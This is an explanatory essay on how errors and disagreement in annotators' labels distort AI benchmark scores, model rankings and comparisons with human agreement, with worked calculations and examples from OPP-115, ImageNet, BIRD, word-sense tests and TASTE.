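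Removing disputed segments also affects some categories more than others. By the earlier estimates, students disagreed about Other in 28% of OPP-115 segments, but about Do Not Track in only 0.3%. A benchmark without disputed segments would have many clearly worded passages and too few of the vague ones that people most need help with. A benchmark maker can keep the ambiguous items and report separate scores for unanimous and disputed ones, as Brackin did, or keep all the labels and score systems against them.

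## What wrong labels do to scores and rankings

Whichever rule a benchmark maker uses to merge annotators' labels, some labels in the answer key will be wrong. How much they distort the scores depends on how many there are and on whether the tested systems make the same errors as the annotators. The calculations below assume that every item has a right answer. For an ambiguous item, a label is "wrong" only in the sense that it differs from the reading someone chose as the standard.

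### Independent errors

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a segment concerns data retention. Let a be a model's true accuracy and e the share of items with a wrong label. The model earns a point when its answer and the label are both right. It also earns one when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. If the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, then

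measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 8% of labels wrong, three models would score as follows.

| True accuracy | Points where both are right | Points where both are wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.920 | 0 | 0.920 |
| 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.004 | 0.878 |
| 0.90 | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.836 |

The perfect model loses 8 points, and the gap between the other two shrinks from 5 points to 4.2. We can rewrite the formula as e + a(1 − 2e), which shows that independent errors multiply every expected gap between two models by 1 − 2e, here 0.84, but don't change the models' expected order. If we know e, we can undo the effect by solving for a. For the second model, (0.878 − 0.08) / 0.84 = 0.95.

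When there are many possible labels, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, so the third column adds almost no points and the score is close to a(1 − e).

If a fraction e of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model whose errors are independent of the label errors can't be expected to score above 1 − e. If a reliable audit finds that 8% of labels are wrong, that limit is 92%, so a model that scores 95% is probably repeating some of the wrong labels.

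### Errors that the model shares with the key

To drop the assumption of independence, we can split the model's errors in two. Let r be the share of all items on which the model is wrong and the label is right, and s the share on which the model repeats a wrong label. Then

measured accuracy = 1 − e − r + s

The model matches all the right labels except those in r, and it also matches the wrong labels in s. A model with a true accuracy of 0.90 gets 10% of items wrong. If these include all 8% that the annotators got wrong, s is 0.08 and r is 0.02, so the model scores 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.98. The better model in the table, with a true accuracy of 0.95, scores 0.878, and the perfect model scores 0.92.

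Some overlap arises because people and models find the same items difficult. Suppose half the items are easy, and neither the annotators nor the model ever err on them. On the other half, 16% of labels are wrong and the model is right 80% of the time. The average label error rate is still 8% and the model's true accuracy is still 0.90, but the model now scores 0.852 instead of 0.836. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates measured error to true error through the covariance between a model's accuracy on an item and the chance that the item's label is wrong, and notes that the two are generally not independent. In the example the covariance is −0.008, and the score rises by twice that amount.

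Training on labels from the same annotators can produce much more overlap between a model's errors and those in the test key. A model learns which label usually goes with each kind of text. If annotators slip at random on 8% of segments, each kind still has the right label about 92% of the time, so the model learns the right label and its answers are unrelated to the slips in the key. But suppose the annotators consistently mark Third Party when a policy mentions visitors "sharing" information with the site itself. The model learns this misreading from the training labels. Because the same annotators wrote the test key, the model earns points for the misreading, while a model that reads such sentences correctly loses a point each time.

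*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that 3.5% random label noise lowers a text classifier's accuracy by about 0.1 points, but that the same amount of noise lowers it by about 1.3 points if it swaps easily confused labels. If the test labels contained the same swaps, the measured loss would be smaller.

The effect is visible in the four text collections that Nahum and colleagues audited, where models decide whether a text agrees with its source. Two experts relabelled the items in a sample of 640 whose original labels a group of language models had rejected, and found that about 13% of the 640 labels were wrong. A model's accuracy on the corrected labels is a = 1 − r − s, where r is the share of items on which it contradicts a correct label and s is the share on which it repeats a wrong one. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, then s = (measured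 accuracy − a + e) / 2, and s / e is the share of wrong labels that the model repeated.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Wrong labels repeated (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not trained on these datasets | 0.73 | 0.83 | about 12% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on a related task and then on these datasets | 0.87 | 0.87 | about 50% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on these datasets only | 0.76 | 0.73 | about 60% |

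Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models by how well they separated consistent from inconsistent texts. After the correction, GPT-4 rose from third place to first, and the last model in the table fell from second to eighth. Part of GPT-4's rise may come from the study's design, because GPT-4 was in the group of models whose answers determined which labels the experts checked. The experts never saw labels that shared an error with the group's answers, so the true share for GPT-4 is probably higher than 12%.

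The full re-annotation of ImageNet doesn't have this weakness, because people reviewed every photograph. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 photographs that contain at least one object from ImageNet's classes. The original label is wrong for 4,150 of these, or 8.6%, so a model that always gave the correct label would score about 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, scored 91.3%, even though it also made errors on correctly labelled photographs. From its scores on the different groups of photographs, we can calculate that it repeated at least a third of the wrong labels.

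Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points and the scores of three other classifiers trained on ImageNet by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Three general-purpose models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points. Some of that gain comes from more lenient scoring, because naming any of several objects in a photograph now counts as correct. The top two and bottom three models kept their places, but two ImageNet-trained classifiers in the middle of the ranking each dropped two places.

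A model can also learn an answer key's errors by seeing the test answers during training. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to find suspect labels, then checked how often individual models agreed with those it identified as wrong. One reward model, a type of model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. The paper suggests that this model had seen the test data or was tuned too closely to the benchmark. Either would raise its score without making it better at the task.

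### Errors in multi-label keys

In a rare category, a few wrong labels can greatly lower a model's F1 while barely affecting the accuracy of the answer key. Suppose 20 of 1,000 segments concern data retention. The annotator misses five of them and wrongly marks five others, so the key is 99% accurate. A perfect model marks the 20 true segments, but only 15 of these are marked in the key, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If 500 segments concerned retention and the annotator made the same ten errors, the perfect model's F1 would be 0.99.

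Micro and macro averages give different weight to such errors. The next table shows a perfect model's scores on two categories, one with 500 true segments and one with 20.

| Errors in the key | F1, common category | F1, rare category | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five missed and five added in each category | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Fifty missed and fifty added in the common category only | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

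In OPP-115, a few wrong labels in Do Not Track could therefore change the macro average more than dozens in First Party. Those few would barely change the micro average, but it would drop noticeably if the students had often confused First Party with Third Party.

An error in any category can make a segment fail exact match. If each of ten categories is labeled correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent across categories, all ten labels are correct in about 82% of segments (0.98^10), so a perfect model would have an exact match of about 0.82. The score could range from 0.80, if no two errors fell in the same segment, to 0.98, if the errors all fell in the same segments. Long paragraphs probably contain several errors each, so the score against a real answer key with this error rate should be somewhat above 0.82.

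Omitted labels do the most harm to comparisons between models, because they penalise the more thorough model. Suppose 100 segments mention retention, and the annotators mark the 60 where the topic is obvious but miss the 40 where it takes up half a sentence.

| Model | Segments it marks | F1 against the key | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | all 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Superficial | the 60 obvious ones | 1.00 | 0.75 |

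The key reverses the two models' scores exactly. Adding more test segments wouldn't help if the annotators kept missing the same kind of sentence.

### Rankings before and after correction

Rankings of search systems often change little when a different assessor judges the results, and the same has been true of model rankings on some corrected benchmarks. Guo re-scored 103 image classifiers on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, where about a third of the images had no correct label in the answer key. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

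The order stayed stable even though many individual verdicts changed. On images that contain an ImageNet object, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 26% of its former errors became correct and 13% of its former successes became errors. The correction therefore changed the verdict on about 18% of the images. When Guo instead added the corrected labels to the old ones and accepted either, the same model gained 8 points. That method cannot lower a score, because a model still gets credit for matching an old label that was wrong.

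A tau of 0.93 is also less reassuring for models with similar scores than it sounds. The 103 models range from older networks to models pretrained on billions of images, so many of the pairs used to calculate tau probably have scores too far apart for corrected labels to reverse their order.

Rankings change more when the models have learned from different labels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report about it. They scored the same stored answers to 4,861 items against three answer keys: the original labels, a 2022 revision, and their own correction of that revision. The table shows five of the eleven systems.

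| System | Original key | 2022 revision | 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH, trained on labelled word senses | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC, trained on labelled word senses | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH fell from first place to sixth even though its answers stayed the same. To test whether training labels cause such errors, Philippov and colleagues had language models relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems, including ConSeC, without changing their design. The systems improved by several points of F1 on test sets that were not part of this relabelling. This is stronger evidence than the table because only the training labels differed.

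The 2026 correction was one-sided. Three lexicographers reviewed only 363 items, chosen because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 runs disputed the label, and changed 211 labels. The interface highlighted the senses that earlier annotators and models had favoured, without showing which came from the old key and which from a model. So each change could only favour an answer that GPT-5.5 had already considered. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives language models an advantage, but point out that Claude Fable 5, released after the items were chosen, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The gains are therefore probably not peculiar to GPT-5.5, but language models from different companies may share errors that the selection could not reveal.

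Much of the change in scores comes from very fine distinctions between word senses. GPT-5.5 scored 10.2 points higher with the latest answer key than with the original, but only 4.0 points higher when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses. Even with merged senses, SANDWiCH still fell from first place to below the language models in the table.

Correction can also change what the test measures. Penquitt and colleagues scored six object detectors against their new annotations, using average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. On COCO, only two pairs of neighbouring detectors swapped places. On KITTI, the three detectors fine-tuned on the original labels fell sharply, and the best of them dropped from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Some of the detections previously counted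 as its false alarms were real objects that had no label. But the new annotations also cover regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled. The fine-tuned detectors had learned to follow the old labelling rule, so their drop is poor evidence of how well they would score if someone kept that rule and corrected only the mistakes.

The largest change in rankings comes from BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn a question into a database query written in SQL. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, drew 100 of its 1,534 development questions at random and corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the former leader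 fell to seventh. Systems moved by five places on average and by up to nine. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.32.

For 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's result from wrong to right, and in 11 of these CHESS's original query had already matched the corrected reference. Five of the reference errors were omissions of the keyword DISTINCT, without which a query counts duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned system, made the same omission as the annotators on two questions and lost credit for both after the correction. These shared mistakes explain only a small part of its fall from 56% to 52%, because it lost credit on 13 questions in all, and on ten of those Jin and Zhu had changed the wording or background information as well as the query.

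Because the questions changed too, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels as cleanly as re-scoring stored answers does. The corrected ranking is still better for choosing a system, because it is based on clearer questions with more accurate labels.

### Label error and sampling error

The sample of 100 questions is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 81% runs from about 73% to 89%. When 16 systems score within a narrow range, small changes in score produce large changes in rank. In BIRD, GSR improved slightly but fell nine places because other systems improved more. However, Jin and Zhu found that the ranking on their 100 original questions agreed well with the ranking on the full development set (correlation 0.85). The corrections therefore probably changed the order more than sampling alone would, but exact ranks are unreliable in both the original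 and corrected versions.

*Sampling error* arises because a benchmark contains only some of the items its maker could have chosen. It shrinks as the number of items grows, but label error doesn't shrink if the same annotators label the extra items in the same way.

| Test items | Expected score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.878 | 0.858 to 0.898 |
| 100,000 | 0.878 | 0.876 to 0.880 |

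Neither interval contains the true accuracy. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of how often the model matches the answer key, but readers may mistake this for a more precise estimate of how often the model is right.

Independent label errors at rate e also increase the number of items a benchmark needs to distinguish two models. They multiply the gap between the models' scores by 1 − 2e but don't change the number of items on which the models differ. Detecting the gap with the same confidence therefore takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many items, or 42% more when e = 0.08.

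Picking the highest-scoring model adds another bias, even if every label is right, because that model has often been lucky with the selection of items. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) split benchmarks into random halves 200 times, ranked models on one half and scored them again on the other. On the language section of LiveBench, the top-ranked model scored an average of 3.2 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half. On Tau2 Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, the difference was only 0.2 points. Detecting this bias requires testing models on new items, since relabelling the old ones can't reveal it.

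### Testing a lead between two systems

If system A scores 88% and system B 85% on 1,000 yes-or-no items, wrong labels could explain the lead only if some of them are on items where the systems gave different answers. Correcting a label on any other item changes both scores by the same amount.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, only A matched the key on 70 and only B did on 40. A leads by 30 items, or 3 points. The standard error of the lead is about √(70 + 40) / 1,000, or 1.05 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.1 points. If all the labels were right, the lead would be unlikely to result from chance in the selection of items.

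Correcting a label on one of A's 70 items makes A wrong and B right, so it reduces the lead by two items. Fifteen wrong labels among the 70, with none among B's 40, would erase the lead. In general, a lead is safe from any pattern of label errors only if it is larger than 2e, twice the share of wrong labels. With 8% of labels wrong, that means more than 16 percentage points, and few leads between good systems would be that large. If the errors were instead independent of both systems, the true lead would be larger than the measured one, at 3 / 0.84, or about 3.6 points.

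Between these extremes, the only way to find out is to relabel the 110 items on which the systems differ. The reviewers should follow the original instructions without seeing the old labels or the systems' answers. If x labels are wrong among A's items and y among B's, the corrected lead is

(70 − 40 − 2x + 2y) / 1,000

Suppose the reviewers find 12 wrong labels among A's items and 4 among B's. The lead falls to 14 items, or 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.7 to 3.5. Because the interval includes zero, the benchmark no longer shows that A is better, though it may be. Reviewing all 110 items also avoids the bias of a one-sided audit, because the reviewers check the labels that helped A as closely as those that helped B.

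When reviewers find both systems' answers defensible, they can calculate the lead twice, once under each reading. If the lead holds under only one reading, it depends on which rule is chosen. When there are more than two possible labels, the review also needs to include items on which the systems gave different answers and neither matched the key, because one of them may have been right.

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points (19 of 4,861 items) on the corrected word-sense test. The confidence interval for this lead already includes zero, and as few as ten wrong labels could reverse the ranking. Lexicographers have not reviewed 4,554 of the labels.

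Items on which both systems agree can also affect the gap in F1, so reviewers should check a random sample of those too and recalculate both scores. In rare categories, a small difference in F1 may come down to one or two items. Wang and colleagues' classifiers differed by at most 0.02, which for Policy Change amounts to one or two sentences if the key requires full agreement.

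## Comparing a model's score with human agreement

Researchers often compare a model's score with how well the annotators agreed with each other. The score usually measures how well the model matches a key merged from several people's labels, while human agreement measures how well individuals match each other. Because of this difference, 75% agreement between two people doesn't show that no model can meaningfully score higher, as some researchers assume, or that a model that does is better than people, as others conclude.

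### Why a model can score above human agreement

Suppose three annotators each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. Their majority vote is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of questions. The table shows how two models would score if their errors were independent of the annotators' errors.

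| Model | Agreement with one annotator | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 68% | 74% |
| Always right | 80% | 90% |

The first model is exactly as accurate as each annotator, but it scores six points above the 68% human agreement because the merged key contains fewer errors than one person's labels. The perfect model scores 90%, so human agreement is not an upper limit on a model's score. The perfect model loses points only where the key is wrong, and a model that shares those errors can score even higher.

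A model can also score higher than human agreement when no answer is wrong. If 60% of people find a joke hateful and 40% don't, two people picked at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time and with the majority of a large group nearly always. It predicts the majority's opinion well, but that doesn't make it a better judge of what is hateful than the 40% who disagree.

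Individual judgements can be very noisy even when their average is fairly stable. For a benchmark of plant-based foods, *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used untrained tasters' ratings of how closely each product resembled the animal-based original. Agreement between tasters was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.077. But each product had at least 100 ratings, and the split-half reliability of the average rankings, which compares one half of the tasters with the other, was 0.825.

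Thomas and colleagues treat 0.825 as an approximate ceiling for models. If that figure means that the two halves of the panel put 82.5% of product pairs in the same order, the ceiling is too low. Two halves that each ordered 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would agree on about 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A perfect model would then match either half on about 90% of pairs, and the full panel on more.

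### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on OPP-115

Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, with the law students who labelled OPP-115. Each model labelled ten of the policies, chosen from popular websites, for First Party Collection/Use and Third Party Sharing/Collection. The models did this with a short prompt and, separately, with a longer one that included definitions.

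The best F1 was 84.5% for Third Party and 72.7% for First Party. Aryal and colleagues set both figures beside the students' kappa of 0.76, which was the same for the two categories. They concluded that the best model outperformed human agreement on Third Party and lagged slightly behind it on First Party, where models "may not yet replace expert human annotators". (The paper's detailed results give slightly higher best scores, 84.9% and 74.5%. These fit the precision and recall printed with them, so they are probably the correct ones.)

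F1 and kappa can't be compared directly. Only kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so the same pair of annotators will usually have a higher F1 than kappa.

### Converting kappa to F1

We can calculate F1 between two people by treating one person's labels as the answer key and the other's as a system's output. Suppose each person marks the same share p of the segments, and let d be the share that both mark. Precision, recall and F1 then all equal d / p.

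Each person marks a share p − d alone, so Artstein and Poesio's formula for two annotators with equal label rates becomes

kappa = d / p − (p − d) / (1 − p)

The first term is F1, and solving for it gives

F1 = p + kappa × (1 − p)

For p we can use the coverage that Wilson and colleagues published, 0.27 for First Party and 0.21 for Third Party:

First Party: 0.27 + 0.76 × 0.73 ≈ 0.82

Third Party: 0.21 + 0.76 × 0.79 ≈ 0.81

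| | Third Party | First Party |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's F1 | 84.5% | 72.7% |
| Compared with a kappa of 0.76 | 8.5 points above | 3.3 points below |
| Compared with the estimated F1 between two students | about 3 points above | about 10 points below |

With the scores from the detailed results, the last row would be about 4 points above and 8 points below. With either set of scores, the model is roughly level with a student on Third Party instead of clearly ahead, and well behind on First Party instead of slightly behind.

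The human figures are estimates. Coverage is the share of segments that at least two students marked, which isn't quite the share that an average student marked. This difference matters little, because raising p by 0.10 would raise F1 by only 0.024. The kappas add more uncertainty, because they describe all 115 policies and the students may have agreed better or worse on these ten.

The answer keys also differ. The students' kappa measures agreement on whole segments, but Aryal and colleagues scored the models against "consolidated-1.0", a merged version of the detailed annotations that includes practices marked by only one student. If they counted every practice in that file, their key was close to a union of the students' labels, so a model would lose recall for each doubtful label it left out.

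The key can't explain the whole shortfall on First Party, though. In the best run, nearly a quarter of Gemini's First Party labels were missing from the key, even though a union would include any label chosen by at least one student. Gemini may have made mistakes, or, because the category's boundary is unclear, it may have counted implied collection more often than the students did.

Aryal and colleagues also scored the models against each of the nine students who had read these policies. With the short prompt and both categories combined, Gemini's F1 ranged from 66.1% to 80.3%, averaging 75.1%. Against the merged key, it was 79.4%. Because four of the nine scores were above 76%, they describe using the model as comparable to adding another human annotator. All nine scores are below the estimated 81% to 82% between two students.

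Three students read every policy, so anyone with the corpus can calculate the F1 between students on the same ten policies instead of estimating it. If that F1 is near 82%, Gemini agrees with the students noticeably less than they agree with each other.

### Scoring people against the same key

To compare people and models fairly, researchers score both on the same items against the same answer key. In a *leave-one-out* comparison, they remove one annotator, build a key from the others' labels, and score both the removed annotator and the model against it. They repeat this for every annotator and average the results.

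Removing an annotator's vote from the key before scoring them matters because the vote gives them an advantage over the model. In the earlier example with three annotators who are each right 80% of the time, an annotator matches the majority vote of all three on 84% of questions, while an equally accurate model matches it on only 74%. With the annotator's vote removed and ties between the other two broken at random, both score 68%. With only three annotators, as in OPP-115, it is simpler to score against each of the other two separately and average the scores.

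Thomas and colleagues use this method in *TasteBench*. They scored each taster against the average of the other tasters, using only products that the taster had tried. The median taster put 65.0% of product pairs in the right order. On the same pairs, the best model scored 66.1% (95% confidence interval 60.4% to 71.6%), so the data don't show whether it is better or worse than the median taster. The paper's claim that the model is equivalent to about two tasters uses the model's score of 68.3% on all pairs, including some that the human scores leave out.

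*MindTailor* (2026) compares two agreement figures that have less in common. Experts rated responses from four systems for emotional support, and language models judged the same responses. Excluding ties, the models' preferences matched the experts' in 77% of cases, which the paper describes as slightly below a reference figure for agreement between humans. That figure appears to come from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which different people judged ordinary chatbot answers. Experts may agree less often about emotional support than people do about chatbot answers. If so, the models could match the experts as often as another expert would and still fall below the reference.

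### Rater equivalence

Leave-one-out scores show whether a model does better or worse than one person. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose a finer measure called *rater equivalence*, the number of human raters whose combined labels predict another rater's labels as well as the model does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside one rater's labels.
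2. Combine the labels of one, two, three or more of the remaining raters, and score each of these panels against the rater set aside.
3. Score the model against the same rater.
4. Repeat with other raters set aside, and average the scores.

Plotting the panels' average scores against their size gives a *power curve*. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score. For raters who are each right 80% of the time and combine their labels by majority vote, the curve looks like this:

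| Raters in the panel | Match with another rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 2 (ties broken at random) | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% |

A model that matches another rater 72% of the time falls between a panel of two raters (68%) and a panel of three (73.8%). Its rater equivalence is 2 + (72 − 68) / (73.8 − 68), or about 2.7. This corresponds to using three raters for about 70% of items and two for the rest.

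The second rater adds nothing in this table because a majority vote discards useful information. If two raters disagree, the item is probably uncertain, but the vote still produces a definite yes or no. A weak rule for combining labels lowers the human panel's score, which raises the model's rater equivalence. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend a rule that turns the panel's labels into a probability for the next rater's label. They prove that their version is optimal when predictions are scored by *cross-entropy*, which penalises a prediction more the lower the probability it gave to the label the rater chose.

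Measuring rater equivalence requires many labels per item. In OPP-115, three students labeled each policy. One student's labels are needed for scoring, so a panel can have at most two students. A model that beat those panels could only be reported as equivalent to at least two raters.

The measure also can't show whether the raters are right. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against individual raters when several answers can be valid, or when errors on obvious items matter more than errors on borderline ones. They don't recommend it when each item has one true answer and only that answer counts, because a classifier that shares the raters' errors can score as well as a perfect one. They prove that no number of raters is guaranteed to fix this, and that a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly. Biopsies are therefore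 a better check on a tumour detection system than more radiologists.

### Predicting researchers' preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so the answer key consists of human preferences. In its summary of the project, Anthropic gives this as the reason for looking for cases where people agree. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human researchers is 77%.

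To build the key, ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each label in the key compares two proposals and comes from one researcher who was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart. The human estimate is based on the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. People and models are therefore scored against the same key, and no researcher is scored against their own label.

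The human figure is still partly artificial. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answered different prompts, and often none of these other researchers had scored both. When none had, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal separately, often from two different people, and compared them. They believe this slightly underestimates human agreement, because one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. They also left out seven pairs with tied scores. Counting each tie as half right would lower the estimate from 77% to about 75%.

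Both figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70% for Fable 5 and 68% to 86% for the researchers. The true intervals are wider because the pairs involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear ten times. Baig and colleagues had dropped some pairs to limit these repeats, and dropping different ones at random gave human estimates that ranged from 70% to 82%. The researchers are probably ahead of the model, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

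The 77% applies only to this selected set of pairs. Before discussion and without any filter for confidence, the researchers agreed on 53% of pairs. Fable 5's 60% is not comparable with this lower figure, because the model was tested on pairs chosen for having a clear preference. Baig and colleagues also justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, so a new group of researchers might agree somewhat less than 77% of the time.

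A model could also score above 77% without having better judgement than researchers in general. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so learning that person's preferences would help a model's score a great deal. When Baig and colleagues included examples of researchers' ratings in the prompt, models often used shortcuts such as checking which techniques particular researchers liked, so the main test leaves these examples out.

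On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The published schedule confirms this, with 90 minutes to read and score fifteen proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Researchers could still disagree about these after hours of reading, so human agreement would probably remain well short of 100%.

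*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its standard, rather than agreement between experts. At least two experts try each task, all with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant. The best attempt is harder to beat than a typical expert's, and it gets harder to beat as more experts take part. If attempts were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, the best of two would average 67 and the best of four would average 80. A model that falls short of the best attempt may still do better than most of the experts.

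## Evaluation that keeps the disagreement

An answer key built by majority vote records a category the same way whether all three students marked it or only two did. Agreement figures show how common such splits are, but not which items they occur on. Some researchers therefore score systems without choosing one right answer per item.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

Suppose five people judge whether a comment is toxic, and three say yes. A majority-vote label records only "yes", while a *soft label* records the shares, 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. A model does well if its own probabilities are close to those shares. Researchers can read the probabilities directly from some models, or estimate them by asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers.

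One measure of closeness is cross-entropy, which also serves for rater equivalence:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(k) × log₂ q(k)

Here p(k) is the share of annotators who chose label k, and q(k) is the probability the model assigned to it. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9, each yes vote scores −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 and each no vote scores −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32. The average over the five votes is (3 × 0.15 + 2 × 3.32) / 5 = 1.42. Lower is better, and the lowest possible score on this item is 0.97, for predicting exactly 0.6. Subtracting that minimum gives the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0 for a perfect match.

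Cross-entropy becomes infinite if a model rules out a label that somebody chose. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

JSD = ½ Σ p(k) × log₂ (p(k) / m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) × log₂ (q(k) / m(k))

For the same model, m is 0.75 for yes and 0.25 for no. The two sums are 0.078 and 0.105, so the divergence is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.30 here. The table also includes *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

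| Model's probability of "yes" | Majority key | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | right | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | wrong | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | right | 1.42 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | right | infinite | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Only the second model is wrong when scored against the majority label, although its probabilities are closer to the annotators' votes than those of the last two models.

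Five votes give a poor estimate of what people in general think. If three of five say yes, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. Even a model that predicted the true share exactly would look inaccurate when scored against five votes. If the true share is 60%, its total variation from five random votes averages 0.33, slightly worse than the second model's score in the table. With 100 votes, the average falls to about 0.08.

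With a single vote per item, total variation gives the better score to the wrong model. On items where 60% of people would say yes, a model that predicts 0.6 has an average distance of 0.96, while one that is certain of "yes" has an average distance of 0.80. Cross-entropy doesn't have this bias, because its average over enough items is lowest for a model that predicts the true shares, even with one vote per item. A benchmark with few raters can therefore still compare models by cross-entropy if it has many items, but it can't show how contested any one item is.

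### Accepting every defensible answer

A vote also hides an annotator's own doubt, because someone who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one, and that choice counts the same as one made with certainty. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition *rating indeterminacy* and study its effect on *judge models*, language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge model by checking how well it agrees with human ratings.

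Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 20% of raters would accept only "yes", 50% only "no" and 30% either. If each rater must choose one answer, and those who accept either split evenly, 35% say yes and 65% say no. A group in which 35% would accept only "yes" and 65% only "no" would produce the same votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from the votes unless the task has an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable.

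In the example, half the raters accept "yes" and 80% accept "no". A benchmark that credits any answer at least half the raters accept would credit both, while a majority key credits only "no".

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, such as whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. They picked the best judge by each of several agreement measures, then checked how often it made the same decisions as people about which content to block and how well it estimated how common a property is. On toxicity, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last. With response sets as the standard, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine models and reports losses of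 up to 31%.

These judge models are now old, so their ranking no longer matters much. The models differed in what they did when both answers seemed reasonable. In the fluency task, a judge that had called a summary not fluent would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. Two judges with the same opinions can therefore give different answers when forced to choose one.

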